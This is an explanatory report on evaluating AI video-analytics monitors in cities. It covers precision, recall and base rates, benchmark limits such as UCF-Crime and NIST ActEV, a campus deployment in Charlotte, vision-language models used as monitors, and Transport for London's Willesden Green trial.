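# City AI video analytics in the field: what deployments show about evaluating AI monitors

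## What city video analytics do and how their errors are counted

City video analytics is software that examines footage from street, station and traffic cameras as it arrives and notifies someone when it detects a specified thing, such as a bag left on a platform, a crowd growing too dense, a stolen car or a wanted face. It is a kind of monitor, a system that watches a stream of events and raises alerts for people or other systems to act on. Cities, police forces and transport operators buy monitors because they own far more cameras than their staff can watch. The French national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d’évaluation's official evaluation of a French trial of the technology around the 2024 Paris Olympics. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning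 Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), which argues for automation, notes that one operator in a conventional control room may face dozens of streams, and that the ability to spot events drops after a fairly short time.

Buyers often choose among these products based on tests. For the French trial, officials tested five competing systems on footage the interior ministry had prepared for the comparison. How well a good test score predicts a monitor's behavior on site depends largely on two factors outside the software: how rare the event is at the site and how closely the site resembles the test footage.

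### From camera to response

Video analytics start with a camera, often one already installed. At Willesden Green station, for example, Transport for London ran detection models on images from the existing CCTV and sent notifications to station staff. A network carries the video to a server, unless the camera runs the software itself. The Comité d’évaluation warns that a camera connected by 4G may not send enough images per second for detection to work properly.

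On the server, a detection model analyzes the images. In the French trial, the suppliers trained their models before deployment on many short clips, each labeled by whether it showed an event such as a person falling. The models did not keep learning once they were in use.

A detection becomes an alert only when it satisfies a rule. During calibration, technicians drew a zone on each camera's picture and set a threshold for the event, such as a number of people per square meter. Operators in the French trial often defined excessive density as more than ten people at a density above five per square meter. For an abandoned bag, the rule might be that nobody has stood beside it for a minute. Systems that compare what they read against a list use that comparison instead of this kind of rule. When the condition is met, the software stamps the video with the time and type of event and prompts an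 operator to look at that stream.

The operator checks the picture and decides whether to send anyone. In the French systems, the alert named the event but didn't mark the part of the image that triggered it. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, would have liked that part marked, but SNCF preferred its staff to analyze the picture without being steered by the software. An alert is of little use if nobody is available to respond, and the Comité d’évaluation suggests switching analysis off when no patrol is on duty.

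### Events, plates and faces

Event detection looks for what is happening in a video without identifying the people in it. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, describes "augmented" cameras as video devices with software that recognizes specific objects, behaviors or events. French law permitted the detection of eight kinds of event and ruled out facial recognition. Whether an alert is correct depends on how someone has defined the event, and people can disagree about whether, for example, a suitcase is abandoned.

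License plate readers turn an image of a passing vehicle into text and compare the text with a hotlist, a list of plates linked to vehicles of interest. A match alerts an officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) cites a crowdsourced map that showed more than 137,000 such cameras in the United States at the end of August 2026, over 80% of them attributed to Flock Safety. Errors can occur when the software misreads a character, or when it reads the plate correctly but matches it to an entry that should no longer be on the list.

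Live face matching also works from a list. The software converts each face into a template, a mathematical representation of its features, and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above the threshold raises an alert, which an officer must assess before approaching anyone. These terms come from the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the glossary for police in England and Wales, which also defines a "zone of recognition" as the space in which a face is sharp and large enough to compare. That zone is generally smaller than the camera's field of view, so a person can cross the camera's view without the software getting a usable image.

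### Four outcomes and three rates

For any of these monitors, each case ends in one of four ways. With an abandoned bag as the event, they are:

| | The monitor raises an alert | The monitor raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| There is an abandoned bag | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN), a miss |
| There is no abandoned bag | False positive (FP), a false alert | True negative (TN) |

Three rates follow from the counts:

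- Alert precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real events that the monitor detects. The miss rate is the remainder.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of non-events that trigger an alert.

The false-positive rate divides false alerts by the number of cases that should not trigger an alert, while the share of alerts that are false divides them by all alerts, so the two numbers can be very far apart. In the College of Policing's worked figures for face matching, recall is 90% if the system correctly flags nine of ten watchlisted people who walk past, and the false alert rate is 0.1% if one person in every 1,000 passing sets off a false alert. (The College divides by everyone who passes, watchlisted or not, which makes almost no difference when few of them are on the list.) If 10,000 people pass and ten of them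 are on the watchlist, a system with these rates produces nine true alerts and about ten false ones, so slightly more than half of its alerts are wrong.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading for rare events. If the event occurs in 1% of cases, a model that never raises an alert is 99% accurate, as Google points out in its teaching material for developers. According to the same material, raising the alert threshold tends to cut false alerts and increase misses, and lowering it does the reverse. A supplier can therefore reduce either kind of error by allowing more of the other, and a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

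A city can calculate precision from its own records, because staff review the alerts and can record which were right. Recall is much harder to measure because a missed event leaves no entry in the alert log. Someone has to watch the footage independently, or stage events and see whether the monitor detects them. The Comité d’évaluation asked for both kinds of check in France and found that operators had rarely had the means to measure misses. To test facial recognition, British police can put officers and staff on a special "Blue Watchlist" and send them through the crowd, so they know exactly how many alerts there should be. Without a check of this sort, the log can't show whether a monitor that raises few alerts is precise or is missing events.

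An alert can be technically correct without being useful. If a monitor reports a person on the railway tracks who is an authorized maintenance worker, the alert matches the programmed definition, but nobody needed it. The Comité d'évaluation calls such cases "operational" false positives, as opposed to "technical" ones, which are software errors. An alert is operationally relevant if it is technically correct and the people responsible also judge it worth acting on. The distinction can be unclear, as when a suitcase's owner is standing just outside the picture. The bag is attended, but the software has followed its rule, and the committee thought it reasonable for an operator to take a look. Two cities could count that alert differently and publish different precision figures for identical performance.

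### When the event is rare

An event's base rate, meaning how often it occurs among all the cases examined, affects precision more than most people expect. The table below shows results for a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate that examines 1,000,000 cases. The middle column assumes 100 real events, and the right-hand column assumes 10,000.

| | 100 real events | 10,000 real events |
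|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 9,500 |
| Missed events | 5 | 500 |
| Non-events | 999,900 | 990,000 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | 9,900 |
| Alert precision | about 0.9% | about 49% |

The software is identical in both columns, and so is its error rate on each kind of case. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

Precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. In the rare case, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about 49%. As a rule of thumb, for half the alerts to be true, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate.

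Axelsson (1999) described this problem in computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The example is a hypothetical small network that generates a million log records a day, about twenty of which belong to break-ins. Even if a detector caught all twenty, it would need a false-positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a hundred false alarms and two real intrusions a day, about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms. Axelsson assumed the inputs and stated the claim about staff as a belief, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor. The Comité d'évaluation likewise warns that operators lose confidence in a system that produces too many false alerts.

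The meaning of an error rate also depends on what counts as a case, and a buyer who sees "1%" without a unit cannot work out how many alerts to expect. A camera recording 25 images per second produces 2.16 million images a day. A 1% false-positive rate per image would mean about 21,600 false detections a day, whereas 1% per one-minute clip would mean about 14. For face matching, the natural unit is a person walking past.

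Test results can hide all this. Many evaluations use a ROC plot, which shows recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Neither quantity depends on the base rate, so the curve looks equally good whether the event makes up half the cases or one in ten thousand. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) showed that readers can draw the wrong conclusion from ROC plots when non-events greatly outnumber events, and recommended plotting precision against recall instead. This helps only if events are about as rare in the test set as they are in the field. If half the test clips contained the event, the monitor in the table would have 99% precision.

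*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) goes further and argues that past a critical scale, no change of threshold or algorithm can keep screening reliable, because coincidental matches accumulate even when each one is extremely unlikely. The argument is mathematical and grew out of a controversy over searches of DNA databases. It applies most directly to face matching, where each name added to the watchlist creates another opportunity for a coincidental match, and less to a camera checking one doorway for intruders.

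A monitor with low precision can still be worth buying. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* observes, and people put up with them because the inconvenience is small and a fire can kill. Whether false alerts are tolerable depends on how much work and disruption each check causes and how fast the alerts arrive. At ten seconds each, checking the 10,094 alerts in the rare case would take 28 hours. Spread over a year, that is under five minutes a day. If the million cases go by in a single day, it is more than three people's full shifts to find 95 events. Ten seconds is only enough for a glance at a screen. An alert that sends officers to stop a car or a pedestrian takes far more time and also burdens the person stopped.

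### Why a street is an open world

The software's false-positive rate, treated so far as fixed, changes between the test and the street because the non-events differ. Most trained models rely on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, which is that nothing exists beyond the categories in the data. A model trained on cats and dogs, for example, treats the world as containing only cats and dogs. An open world is a setting with objects, behavior and conditions that nobody listed or labeled in advance.

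The designers of abandoned-object detectors had suitcases and backpacks in mind, but the systems in the French trial also raised alerts for benches, cleaning buckets, puddles and, more troublingly, people sitting still, including homeless people. The fire detectors reacted to headlights, illuminated signs and fountains catching the light at sunrise or sunset. Each error is easy to understand afterwards, and engineers could add any one of these cases to the training data, but there is no end to the possible cases. People can carry anything into a street, shopkeepers move their signs, the weather changes, and a knock can shift the camera so that its detection zone covers the wrong patch of ground.

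One remedy is to have the software answer "unknown" when no category fits well. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) argue that such a system must recognize known categories, label unfamiliar inputs as unknown, collect them for people to name, and then learn the new categories without starting again. They measured the danger as "open space risk". For suitcases, this is roughly how much of everything the model would accept as a suitcase lies far from any suitcase in its training data. They proved that a high enough score threshold can make this risk as low as desired in models whose scores fall steadily with distance from known examples. The model may then recognize little beyond the examples it was trained on. They also warned that simply thresholding the output of a convolutional neural network, then the leading kind of image model, gives no such guarantee, because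 something quite unlike the training data can still get a high score. A city that raises the threshold to stop false alarms from benches and puddles may therefore start missing real bags before those alarms stop.

The definition of the event can change as well. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian on a road, which counts as normal in standard crime footage but would be an emergency to a freeway operator. The correct label depends on both the video and the definition, so a model that has learned one fixed definition will be wrong when the definition changes, however well it analyzes the picture. The paper's system takes the definition as a written description that the user can change. *ESOM* (2026) tests this by pairing the same video with different definitions, so that a pet entering a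 meeting room is abnormal under one and normal under another. Definitions change often on city streets. When the council closes a road for a Saturday market, people walking down the middle of it are no longer an incident, and someone has to update the monitor's definition.

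## What benchmarks measure, and one system followed from laboratory to site

A benchmark is a fixed, labeled set of test material on which developers score and compare their systems. Two kinds matter most for cameras that detect events. The first is collections of videos in which something goes wrong, of which UCF-Crime is the standard example. The second is a series of activity-detection tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. A control room needs to know how many alerts a camera will raise in a day and how many of them will be correct. UCF-Crime scores don't include that information, and NIST scores include only part of it.

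### UCF-Crime and the area under the curve

Sultani, Chen and Shah introduced UCF-Crime in 2018. It has 1,900 long surveillance videos, which total 128 hours according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026). Some videos are ordinary, and the rest show one of 13 kinds of abnormal event, such as fighting or arson. Developers train on 1,610 videos labeled only by whether they contain something abnormal, and test on the other 290, in which annotators have marked the abnormal frames. XD-Violence, a similar collection, has 4,754 videos and mixes surveillance footage with films and online clips.

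The usual metric on UCF-Crime is frame-level AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The model gives every frame an anomaly score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50%.

Scores have climbed slowly. *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Abdulaziz and Bondarev, 2026) reports 79.7% for its own version of a simple 2018 method. The best published score in its comparison is 91.6%, from the 2025 model GS-MoE, and the best from 2026 is 89.4%, from DSANet. Some new papers claim progress with lower scores. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Li and Xiao, September 2026) presents 87.2% as an advance on the state of the art but does not compare its model with the 2025 leaders.

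There are good reasons to distrust the rankings anyway. The usual AUC pools all the test videos, so most comparisons are between an abnormal frame from one camera and a normal frame from another. A model can get many of these right by learning which kinds of recording tend to contain crimes. On site, it might then give one camera a permanently high score and miss an incident on another. Abdulaziz and Bondarev therefore recalculated the scores using only pairs of frames from the same video, which is closer to the task of monitoring a fixed camera.

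| Model | Year | AUC, all videos pooled | AUC, within the same video |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-DMU | 2023 | 87.0% | 74.1% |
| VadCLIP | 2024 | 87.8% | 67.6% |
| π-VAD | 2025 | 90.3% | 79.7% |
| GS-MoE | 2025 | 91.6% | 86.8% |
| DSANet | 2026 | 89.4% | 69.8% |

GS-MoE still ranks first, but DSANet ranks below a model three years older. Abdulaziz and Bondarev also resampled the test videos a thousand times to see how much the scores depended on which videos were included. The pooled score could not reliably separate any two models that used the same visual features and scored half a point apart, although papers report improvements of that size.

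They also found that every model scored normal footage differently depending on its resolution and color encoding. This bias mostly cancels out in the pooled AUC because it affects normal and abnormal frames alike. But because of it, installing new cameras might change how often a city's software raises alerts.

### NIST's activity-detection tests

NIST's ActEV (Activities in Extended Video) series tests whether software can find specified activities in long recordings and mark when they occur. The 20 activities in the 2024 round are mostly mundane, such as opening a car door, putting down an object or texting on a phone. More than 100 actors performed them at a training center, according to NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge*. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* describes footage with scattered activities and long periods that may contain none. Such footage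 is more like ordinary CCTV than a collection of crime videos.

ActEV measures what share of real activities a system misses when it is allowed a fixed rate of false alarms, which in recent rounds is 0.1 per minute. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) explains that NIST scores each activity separately and then averages the results, so the limit is 144 false alarms a day for one activity on one camera. Software that looked for all 20 activities at that setting could raise 2,880 a day.

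Earlier rounds used a time-based allowance for false alarms. *MEVA* (2020), the paper on the dataset behind the tests, defines the measure as the proportion of time in which the system detects an activity when there is none. A two percent limit would allow about 29 minutes of false detections a day, whether they came from one long mistake or hundreds of short ones.

The choice of score can greatly change a result. *Argus++* (Yu, Qian and colleagues, 2022) reports both kinds for a Carnegie Mellon University system. In one 2021 round, the system missed 31% of activities when it was allowed to be wrong for 15% of the time. Its weighted miss rate was 81% when it was limited to 0.15 false alarms a minute.

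NIST has also tested how software performs at a new site. For a "known facility", developers had sample footage, approximate camera locations and a 3D model of the site. For an "unknown facility", they had none of these. In 2021, with a 2% time allowance, Argus++ missed 34% of activities at the known facility and 54% at the unknown one. All nine teams with results for both missed more at the unknown one. Some of the gap may come from harder footage rather than unfamiliar surroundings, because the footage differed too. Still, a city that buys a finished product is in a similar position to the unknown facility unless the supplier adapts the software to the city's cameras.

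These figures are old. The latest round on NIST's site, from 2024, covers only the known facility and reuses a test set from 2022. Teams run the software on their own computers and send in the output.

### Frames, minutes and alerts

The unit of counting matters even more for frame-level scores. For one camera at 25 frames a second, a false-positive rate of just 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in the earlier example, gives very different daily totals depending on the unit counted.

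| One decision per | Decisions per day | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 2,160,000 | 2,160 |
| Second | 86,400 | 86 |
| Minute | 1,440 | 1.4 |

The number of wrong frames doesn't determine the number of false alerts either, because wrong frames tend to come in runs. The 2,160 frames could be a single mistake lasting 86 seconds or 2,160 separate one-frame mistakes. Li and Xiao report that their model wrongly flags 0.54% of the frames in normal videos, about half the rate of an earlier model. On one camera that would be 11,664 frames a day, or nearly eight minutes of video. Since the model works in blocks of 16 frames, these could produce anywhere from one false alert to about 700. A supplier can reduce the number of alerts by merging neighboring detections, or by waiting to see whether a detection persists, which delays the alert, but the AUC doesn't reflect either choice.

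In *From Frames to Events*, Rashvand, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using three models that analyze people's movements. They joined neighboring flagged frames into events and compared these detections with the real events. In the most lenient version, a detection counted as correct if its overlap with a real event was at least 20% of their combined span. On a dataset called NWPUC, the models had AUCs of 62% to 64%. They found 54% to 62% of the events, but fewer than 10% of their detections were correct.

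The researchers present this as a failure that frame-level scoring hides. But an AUC of 62% was already a poor score, so their results on an easier dataset, ShanghaiTech, are more instructive. The best model there had an AUC of 87% and found 91% of the events, but about one in three of its detections was wrong. In that footage, 41% of the frames were abnormal.

### What the test footage leaves out

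In the four test sets that Rashvand and colleagues examined, between 17% and 47% of the frames are abnormal. No street has such a high share of abnormal frames, and the same models would have far lower precision where abnormal events are rarer.

The test sets are also short. All of UCF-Crime contains little more than five days of video, an amount the French railway's 70,000 cameras record in under seven seconds. A false alarm that occurs once a week on each camera, perhaps when the sun is low, could easily be absent from the benchmark, yet it would give the railway 10,000 false alerts a day.

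Benchmarks mostly test for kinds of events listed in advance. UCF-Crime's test videos show the same 13 kinds of events as its training videos, so the score doesn't show whether a system can detect other kinds. In *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?*, Mumcu, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue that this turns anomaly detection into the recognition of familiar actions. What is normal can differ even between parts of one scene. In their example of a boxing match, a fight is normal in the ring but not in the audience. None of the 46 video anomaly detection papers they reviewed from major conferences in 2024 and 2025 modeled normal behavior separately for different locations within a scene.

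Yu and colleagues explain that NIST's scoring assumes people will review the most confident detections. But the tests don't measure how long those reviews take, how often operators dismiss a true alert, or whether anyone is free to respond.

### From benchmark to campus in Charlotte

A group at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte tested a system outside the laboratory by connecting it to 16 existing cameras at a community college, 13 of them indoors (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023, *From Lab to Field*). *Integrating AI into CCTV Systems* (Yao, 2024), a master's thesis on the project, explains that the group did this because earlier researchers had mostly run one or two algorithms in isolation on standard datasets and had not tested the whole chain from camera to user.

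The system looks for unusual behavior by analyzing people's poses. One model finds the people in each frame, a second follows them from frame to frame, and a third locates each person's main joints. A fourth, trained only on normal movement, scores how unusual each sequence of poses is. If the score stays above a threshold for three consecutive batches of 30 frames, the system sends an alert to a phone app. It also sends an alert when the first model detects a prohibited object. To protect privacy, the system does not send the video itself to the cloud service behind the app.

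The team measured speed and endurance. Over 21 hours with eight cameras, the system processed 26.5 to 28.5 frames a second, close to the 30 that each camera supplied. With all 16 cameras, it processed 14.5 to 16.5.

To time the alerts, the researchers placed prohibited items in view and had trained participants stage fights, running 50 trials of each type of event in each set-up. At the college, the average delay between a staged fight and the notification rose from 9.3 seconds with four video streams to 26.8 seconds with 16. The extra streams were copies of one camera's feed, so the result shows the effect of computing load rather than of 16 different scenes. At a busy shop with 12 separate cameras, the average delay was 17.7 seconds.

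On site, the team found problems that a video benchmark cannot reveal. The college's network delayed the pictures by about three seconds before analysis began. To maintain performance, the team also set the database to reset after 50,000 queries or 24 hours.

The study did not measure whether the alerts were right. Its accuracy figures are those the models' developers had published for standard datasets, such as an AUC of 0.85 for the pose-scoring model on the NTU60 dataset. Yao and colleagues designed the staged events to trigger the system consistently, which suits a timing test. They do not report how many of these events the system missed, or how many false alerts it sent during the 21 hours. Recording both would have given a miss rate for staged events and a false-alert rate for the site, though the false-alert rate would have been favorable because the run took place during the summer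 break, when few people were about.

The group's later work suggests that the published accuracy figure was a poor guide to performance on surveillance footage. Rashvand and colleagues ran three other pose-based models on CHAD, the Charlotte group's own surveillance dataset, and got AUCs of 55% to 57%, little better than guessing. The campus system used a different model, so these results don't measure its accuracy.

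The system's crowding alerts also show how a threshold that seems strict can easily produce too many warnings. The software flags unusual crowding when the number of people in view is more than two standard deviations above the historical average for that hour, which Yao and colleagues describe as 95% confidence. But it checks every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. If the counts followed a bell curve, a camera that always had people in view would produce around 390 flags on an ordinary day.

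### Vision-language models as monitors

Vision-language models are general-purpose AI systems that accept pictures or video along with written instructions. Like Liu and colleagues' language-guided system, they let an operator describe in words what to look for.

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on surveillance clips of one to three seconds. When told only to look for abnormal behavior, the model raised hardly any false alerts but missed almost all the abnormal events. With the researchers' own prompt, its precision on one-second ShanghaiTech clips was 100% and its recall was under 2%. When the prompt also listed the kinds of event in the dataset, the best result was 81% precision and 53% recall, on three-second clips. Performance on the CHAD dataset was worse. The improvement came from telling the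 model which events to expect, which a city cannot do for events it hasn't thought of.

That model is small and dates from 2025, and the best current ones have much better vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them involving images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each. On this stricter measure, the same five averaged 86%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

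Consistency matters for a monitor because it answers nearly the same question about nearly the same picture all day. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects, and they repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. A monitor needs to get these things right to tell whether a suitcase has an owner beside it or a platform is too full.

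Moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its consistency score by only 3 percentage points on vision questions, compared with 42 on mathematical and algorithmic ones. Asking several times and taking a majority vote would not be enough either, since about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

The exam probably understates how well these models would do on ordinary pictures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. Individual volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right. The exam used still images, so it did not test whether models can follow an event over time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions and includes visual tracking, also found that models were consistently weak on tasks that are easy for people.

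Cost may keep the best models out of control rooms. Software that submits one-second clips makes 86,400 requests per camera per day, so operators have a strong reason to choose a small model. In the exam's vision category, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 4% for consistency, compared with 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better vision alone would not enable a model to identify what is normal at a particular site. Mumcu and colleagues used StreetScene to test three methods that rely on the general knowledge of pretrained models. StreetScene is footage of a single scene, and its anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. The methods had published AUCs of 80% to 85% on UCF-Crime but scored 49% to 56% on StreetScene, which is roughly chance. A fourth method, VERA, classified every frame as normal, even though its training had included the abnormal videos from the test.

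Two methods that learn from normal footage of the site had published AUCs of 67% on StreetScene. One of them, MLLM-EVAD, also uses a multimodal language model, so a city could have both general knowledge and local training. Even at 67%, a method given an abnormal frame and a normal one will rate the normal frame as more abnormal about one time in three.

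## Transport for London's year-long trial at Willesden Green station

From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran an AI monitor on the CCTV at Willesden Green, a working Underground station in north-west London. The alerts went to supervisors who were also running the station, and TfL kept count of how they responded. TfL called the trial a proof of concept (PoC), and the fullest account is its partly redacted closing report, *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*.

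The mobile operator Virgin Media O2 proposed the idea in February 2021, after similar trials for Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure. A partner company, Integration Wizards, supplied the video analysis. TfL had tried an AI camera before, at Blackhorse Road station in 2019. According to O'Malley's *Test tube*, an article for the political magazine The House, that camera monitored queues at the ticket barriers for just under two weeks to show when a barrier should switch direction. Willesden Green was the first place where TfL used live CCTV to send staff real-time alerts about people's behavior.

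### From 77 uses to 11

TfL began with 77 possible uses, rated 33 of them as high or medium priority, and settled on 11 after discussions with station staff and specialists. Most of the 11 covered several triggers, the specific conditions the software looked for, so it had more than 11 things to detect. "Safeguarding", largely about preventing suicide, had five triggers. The full list contains 30 triggers and counts, from animals on the track to people crawling under a ticket gate, and each would have its own rate of false alerts and misses.

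Some triggers only collected statistics. For example, the system counted 4,276 people with prams and 226 with excessive luggage. TfL thought these counts could help it decide which stations should get step-free access.

Network Rail's engineers had run into problems at a large central London station, and new smart cameras had greatly increased the cost. TfL therefore looked for a smaller station with many passengers and few staff, and used the cameras already there. Before the pandemic, people entered or left Willesden Green about 25,000 times a day.

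TfL also set limits on the system. It would blur every face, keep images for 14 days, record no sound and perform no facial recognition. Managers would not use it to discipline staff or measure their performance.

### Old cameras, staged events and outages

The station's analog cameras were about 20 years old and had not been positioned for this software. Because of the poor picture quality, technicians had to confine most triggers to marked areas of the image, and the system was unlikely to detect anything outside them. Direct sunlight and strong shadows over the benches also interfered with detection.

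Before launching each trigger, the team acted out the event it was meant to detect at the station, sometimes for days. Staff fell over on the stairs so the model could learn what a fall looked like from those cameras. A police firearms officer walked around the closed station with a machete and a handgun.

Staged events can also serve as a seeded test, in which testers create known events in the live setting and count how many the monitor catches. TfL's team used simulations to check whether alerts appeared and reviewed CCTV recordings for missed incidents, but it did not publish how many events it staged or how many were detected. Even a high detection rate would have needed careful interpretation, because the team also trained the models on staged events, and the models may recognize a colleague's repeated pretend falls much more easily than a passenger fainting.

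Several failures were unrelated to model quality. A fire-panel test cut the power and reset a network switch, and TfL discovered that the contractor had not installed the planned backup supply. The router's SIM card reached its data limit, which took the system offline for several days. In September 2022, just before the official start, a video encoder sent about four million frames in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000 and overloaded the processing device.

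The most troubling fault was a broken graphics processor, because the system kept running while some alerts did not appear. The team noticed only because events it had planned did not show up on the dashboard. A supervisor would have seen the same quiet screen as on a day when nothing happened. TfL later added reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the system was processing.

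### What the 44,000 alerts were

Over the year, the system generated more than 44,000 alerts. About 19,000 went to supervisors, an average of 55 a day, and staff acknowledged over 60% of them. TfL describes the other 25,000 or so as automatically acknowledged in its written report and as alerts "for insights" in its closing presentation. Nearly all of these must have concerned fare evasion.

| Trigger | Alerts | Sent to supervisors? |
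|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion (from November 2022) | over 26,000 | No |
| Unauthorized access to closed platforms or platform ends | just over 7,000 | Yes |
| Person over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 | Yes |
| Person on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 | Yes |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 | Yes |
| Loitering in a safeguarding area | 433 | Yes |
| Passengers stranded at gates or stairs | 127 | Yes |
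| Unattended items | 76 | Yes |
| Arms raised | 66 | Yes |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | Yes |
| Person leaning over the platform edge | 39 | Yes |
| Weapons | 6 | Yes |

These are only some of the triggers, and TfL's rounded figures do not match exactly, with more fare evasion alerts than automatic acknowledgments. All the figures include simulations. The simulations hardly matter for the yellow line, but they could account for every weapons alert, since TfL says no real weapons incident occurred.

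The system detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, and it alerted supervisors to people in non-public areas and on the track so they could send someone. Supervisors made more than 300 additional announcements asking people to stand behind the yellow line. If all of these followed yellow-line alerts, about one in seven of those alerts led to an announcement. TfL did not measure how many people then stepped back, or how many would have done so without an announcement.

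According to TfL's closing presentation, staff recorded only 1% of the 44,000 alerts as "Invalid", the label for an incorrect detection. Fast Company Middle East's *Why AI surveillance cameras keep getting it wrong*, however, describes nearly half of them as "false or misdirected". That claim may come from a misreading of the share of alerts sent to supervisors, which was 43%.

The 1% figure isn't an error rate either, because nobody assessed the alerts that staff ignored, and the staged events added correct detections that would not have occurred in normal service. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the account of the bicycle and scooter models, which TfL switched off because they produced "high numbers of false alerts". From the percentages TfL gives, staff must have acknowledged at least 378 of those 644 alerts, but 1% of all the alerts sent to supervisors would be only about 190.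 Staff may have seldom used the "Invalid" label, or the percentage may refer to a larger total.

TfL's dashboard let supervisors label alerts as valid with action required, valid with no action required, or invalid. TfL could have used these labels to publish better figures. A table of label counts for each trigger, excluding staged events, would have shown each trigger's precision among the alerts that staff reviewed. TfL published no overall precision or miss rate.

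### Raised arms, litter, scooters and children

TfL wanted to detect aggression but did not have enough training data, so it had the software detect raised arms, because people often raise their arms in violent situations. Raised arms were a proxy trigger, a visible condition that stands in for something the software can't detect directly. Staff who couldn't reach their radios could also raise their arms to call for help silently.

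O'Malley calls the idea a clever workaround and considers it good enough, although people who had just put their arms in the air sometimes set it off. If someone stretches, the system is right that their arms are raised but wrong to treat this as aggression. The trigger would also miss an aggressor who shouts, shoves or kicks with both arms down. TfL reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts can't show how often the trigger would have caught a real attack. It is easier to defend as an alarm for staff, because they can learn the signal and TfL can rehearse it.

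Several safeguarding triggers were also proxies. TfL set some of their time limits to reflect behavior that had preceded suicide attempts on its network. But most people who sit on a station bench for more than ten minutes are presumably waiting for ordinary reasons, so a large majority of the 1,953 bench alerts could have been accurate and still required no action. That may be acceptable at about five alerts a day, each needing only a glance.

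The model accurately detected litter such as abandoned newspapers and paper cups, but the station already had a regular cleaning schedule, and the many alerts frustrated staff. More training could not have fixed this, so TfL switched the litter trigger off.

The same thing happened at one of the platform-end gates. Whenever a train terminated at Willesden Green, the driver walked through the gate and the system correctly reported a person there. TfL had not realized how often this happened, and it eventually removed the gate from the trial. This had a bigger downside than removing litter from the trial, because the system would no longer report trespassers using the gate either. A rule that recognized drivers or took account of terminating trains might have kept the useful alerts, but it would have needed more development.

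The model itself was inadequate for bicycles and scooters because it could not distinguish an unfolded folding bicycle from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter. Staff had not asked for these triggers; TfL had included them to test whether the technology could handle them. After several months of feedback and testing, TfL turned both off.

The fare evasion software looked for "tailgating", when two people pass through a gate on one opening. Alerts jumped at the times when children travel to and from school, because parents were taking their children through with them. TfL acknowledges that the system was detecting tailgating correctly, but it marked these alerts "Invalid" and then excluded people shorter than the gate. This was a sensible fix, and an easy one because the gate provided a height reference in every image. However, "Invalid" now included some detections that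 matched the original definition, which is another reason to be careful with the 1%.

TfL also improved the fare evasion models by watching hours of recordings to find incidents the models had missed, then training them on those incidents. Alerts then rose sharply, so the earlier models had evidently missed a great deal, although TfL does not say what share. We therefore can't treat a rise in alerts, such as from 3,341 in May 2023 to 3,802 in June, as a rise in fare evasion without knowing whether the software changed in between.

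### How staff used it, and what "acknowledged" means

TfL agreed with the trade unions that use of the dashboard would be voluntary. It briefed more than 20 supervisors in person. After learning that they already had several applications to watch on a single monitor, TfL mounted an iPad beside it to show the alerts. Night staff felt they knew who was in the closed station, so at their request TfL turned off every alert except the person-on-track alert during those hours.

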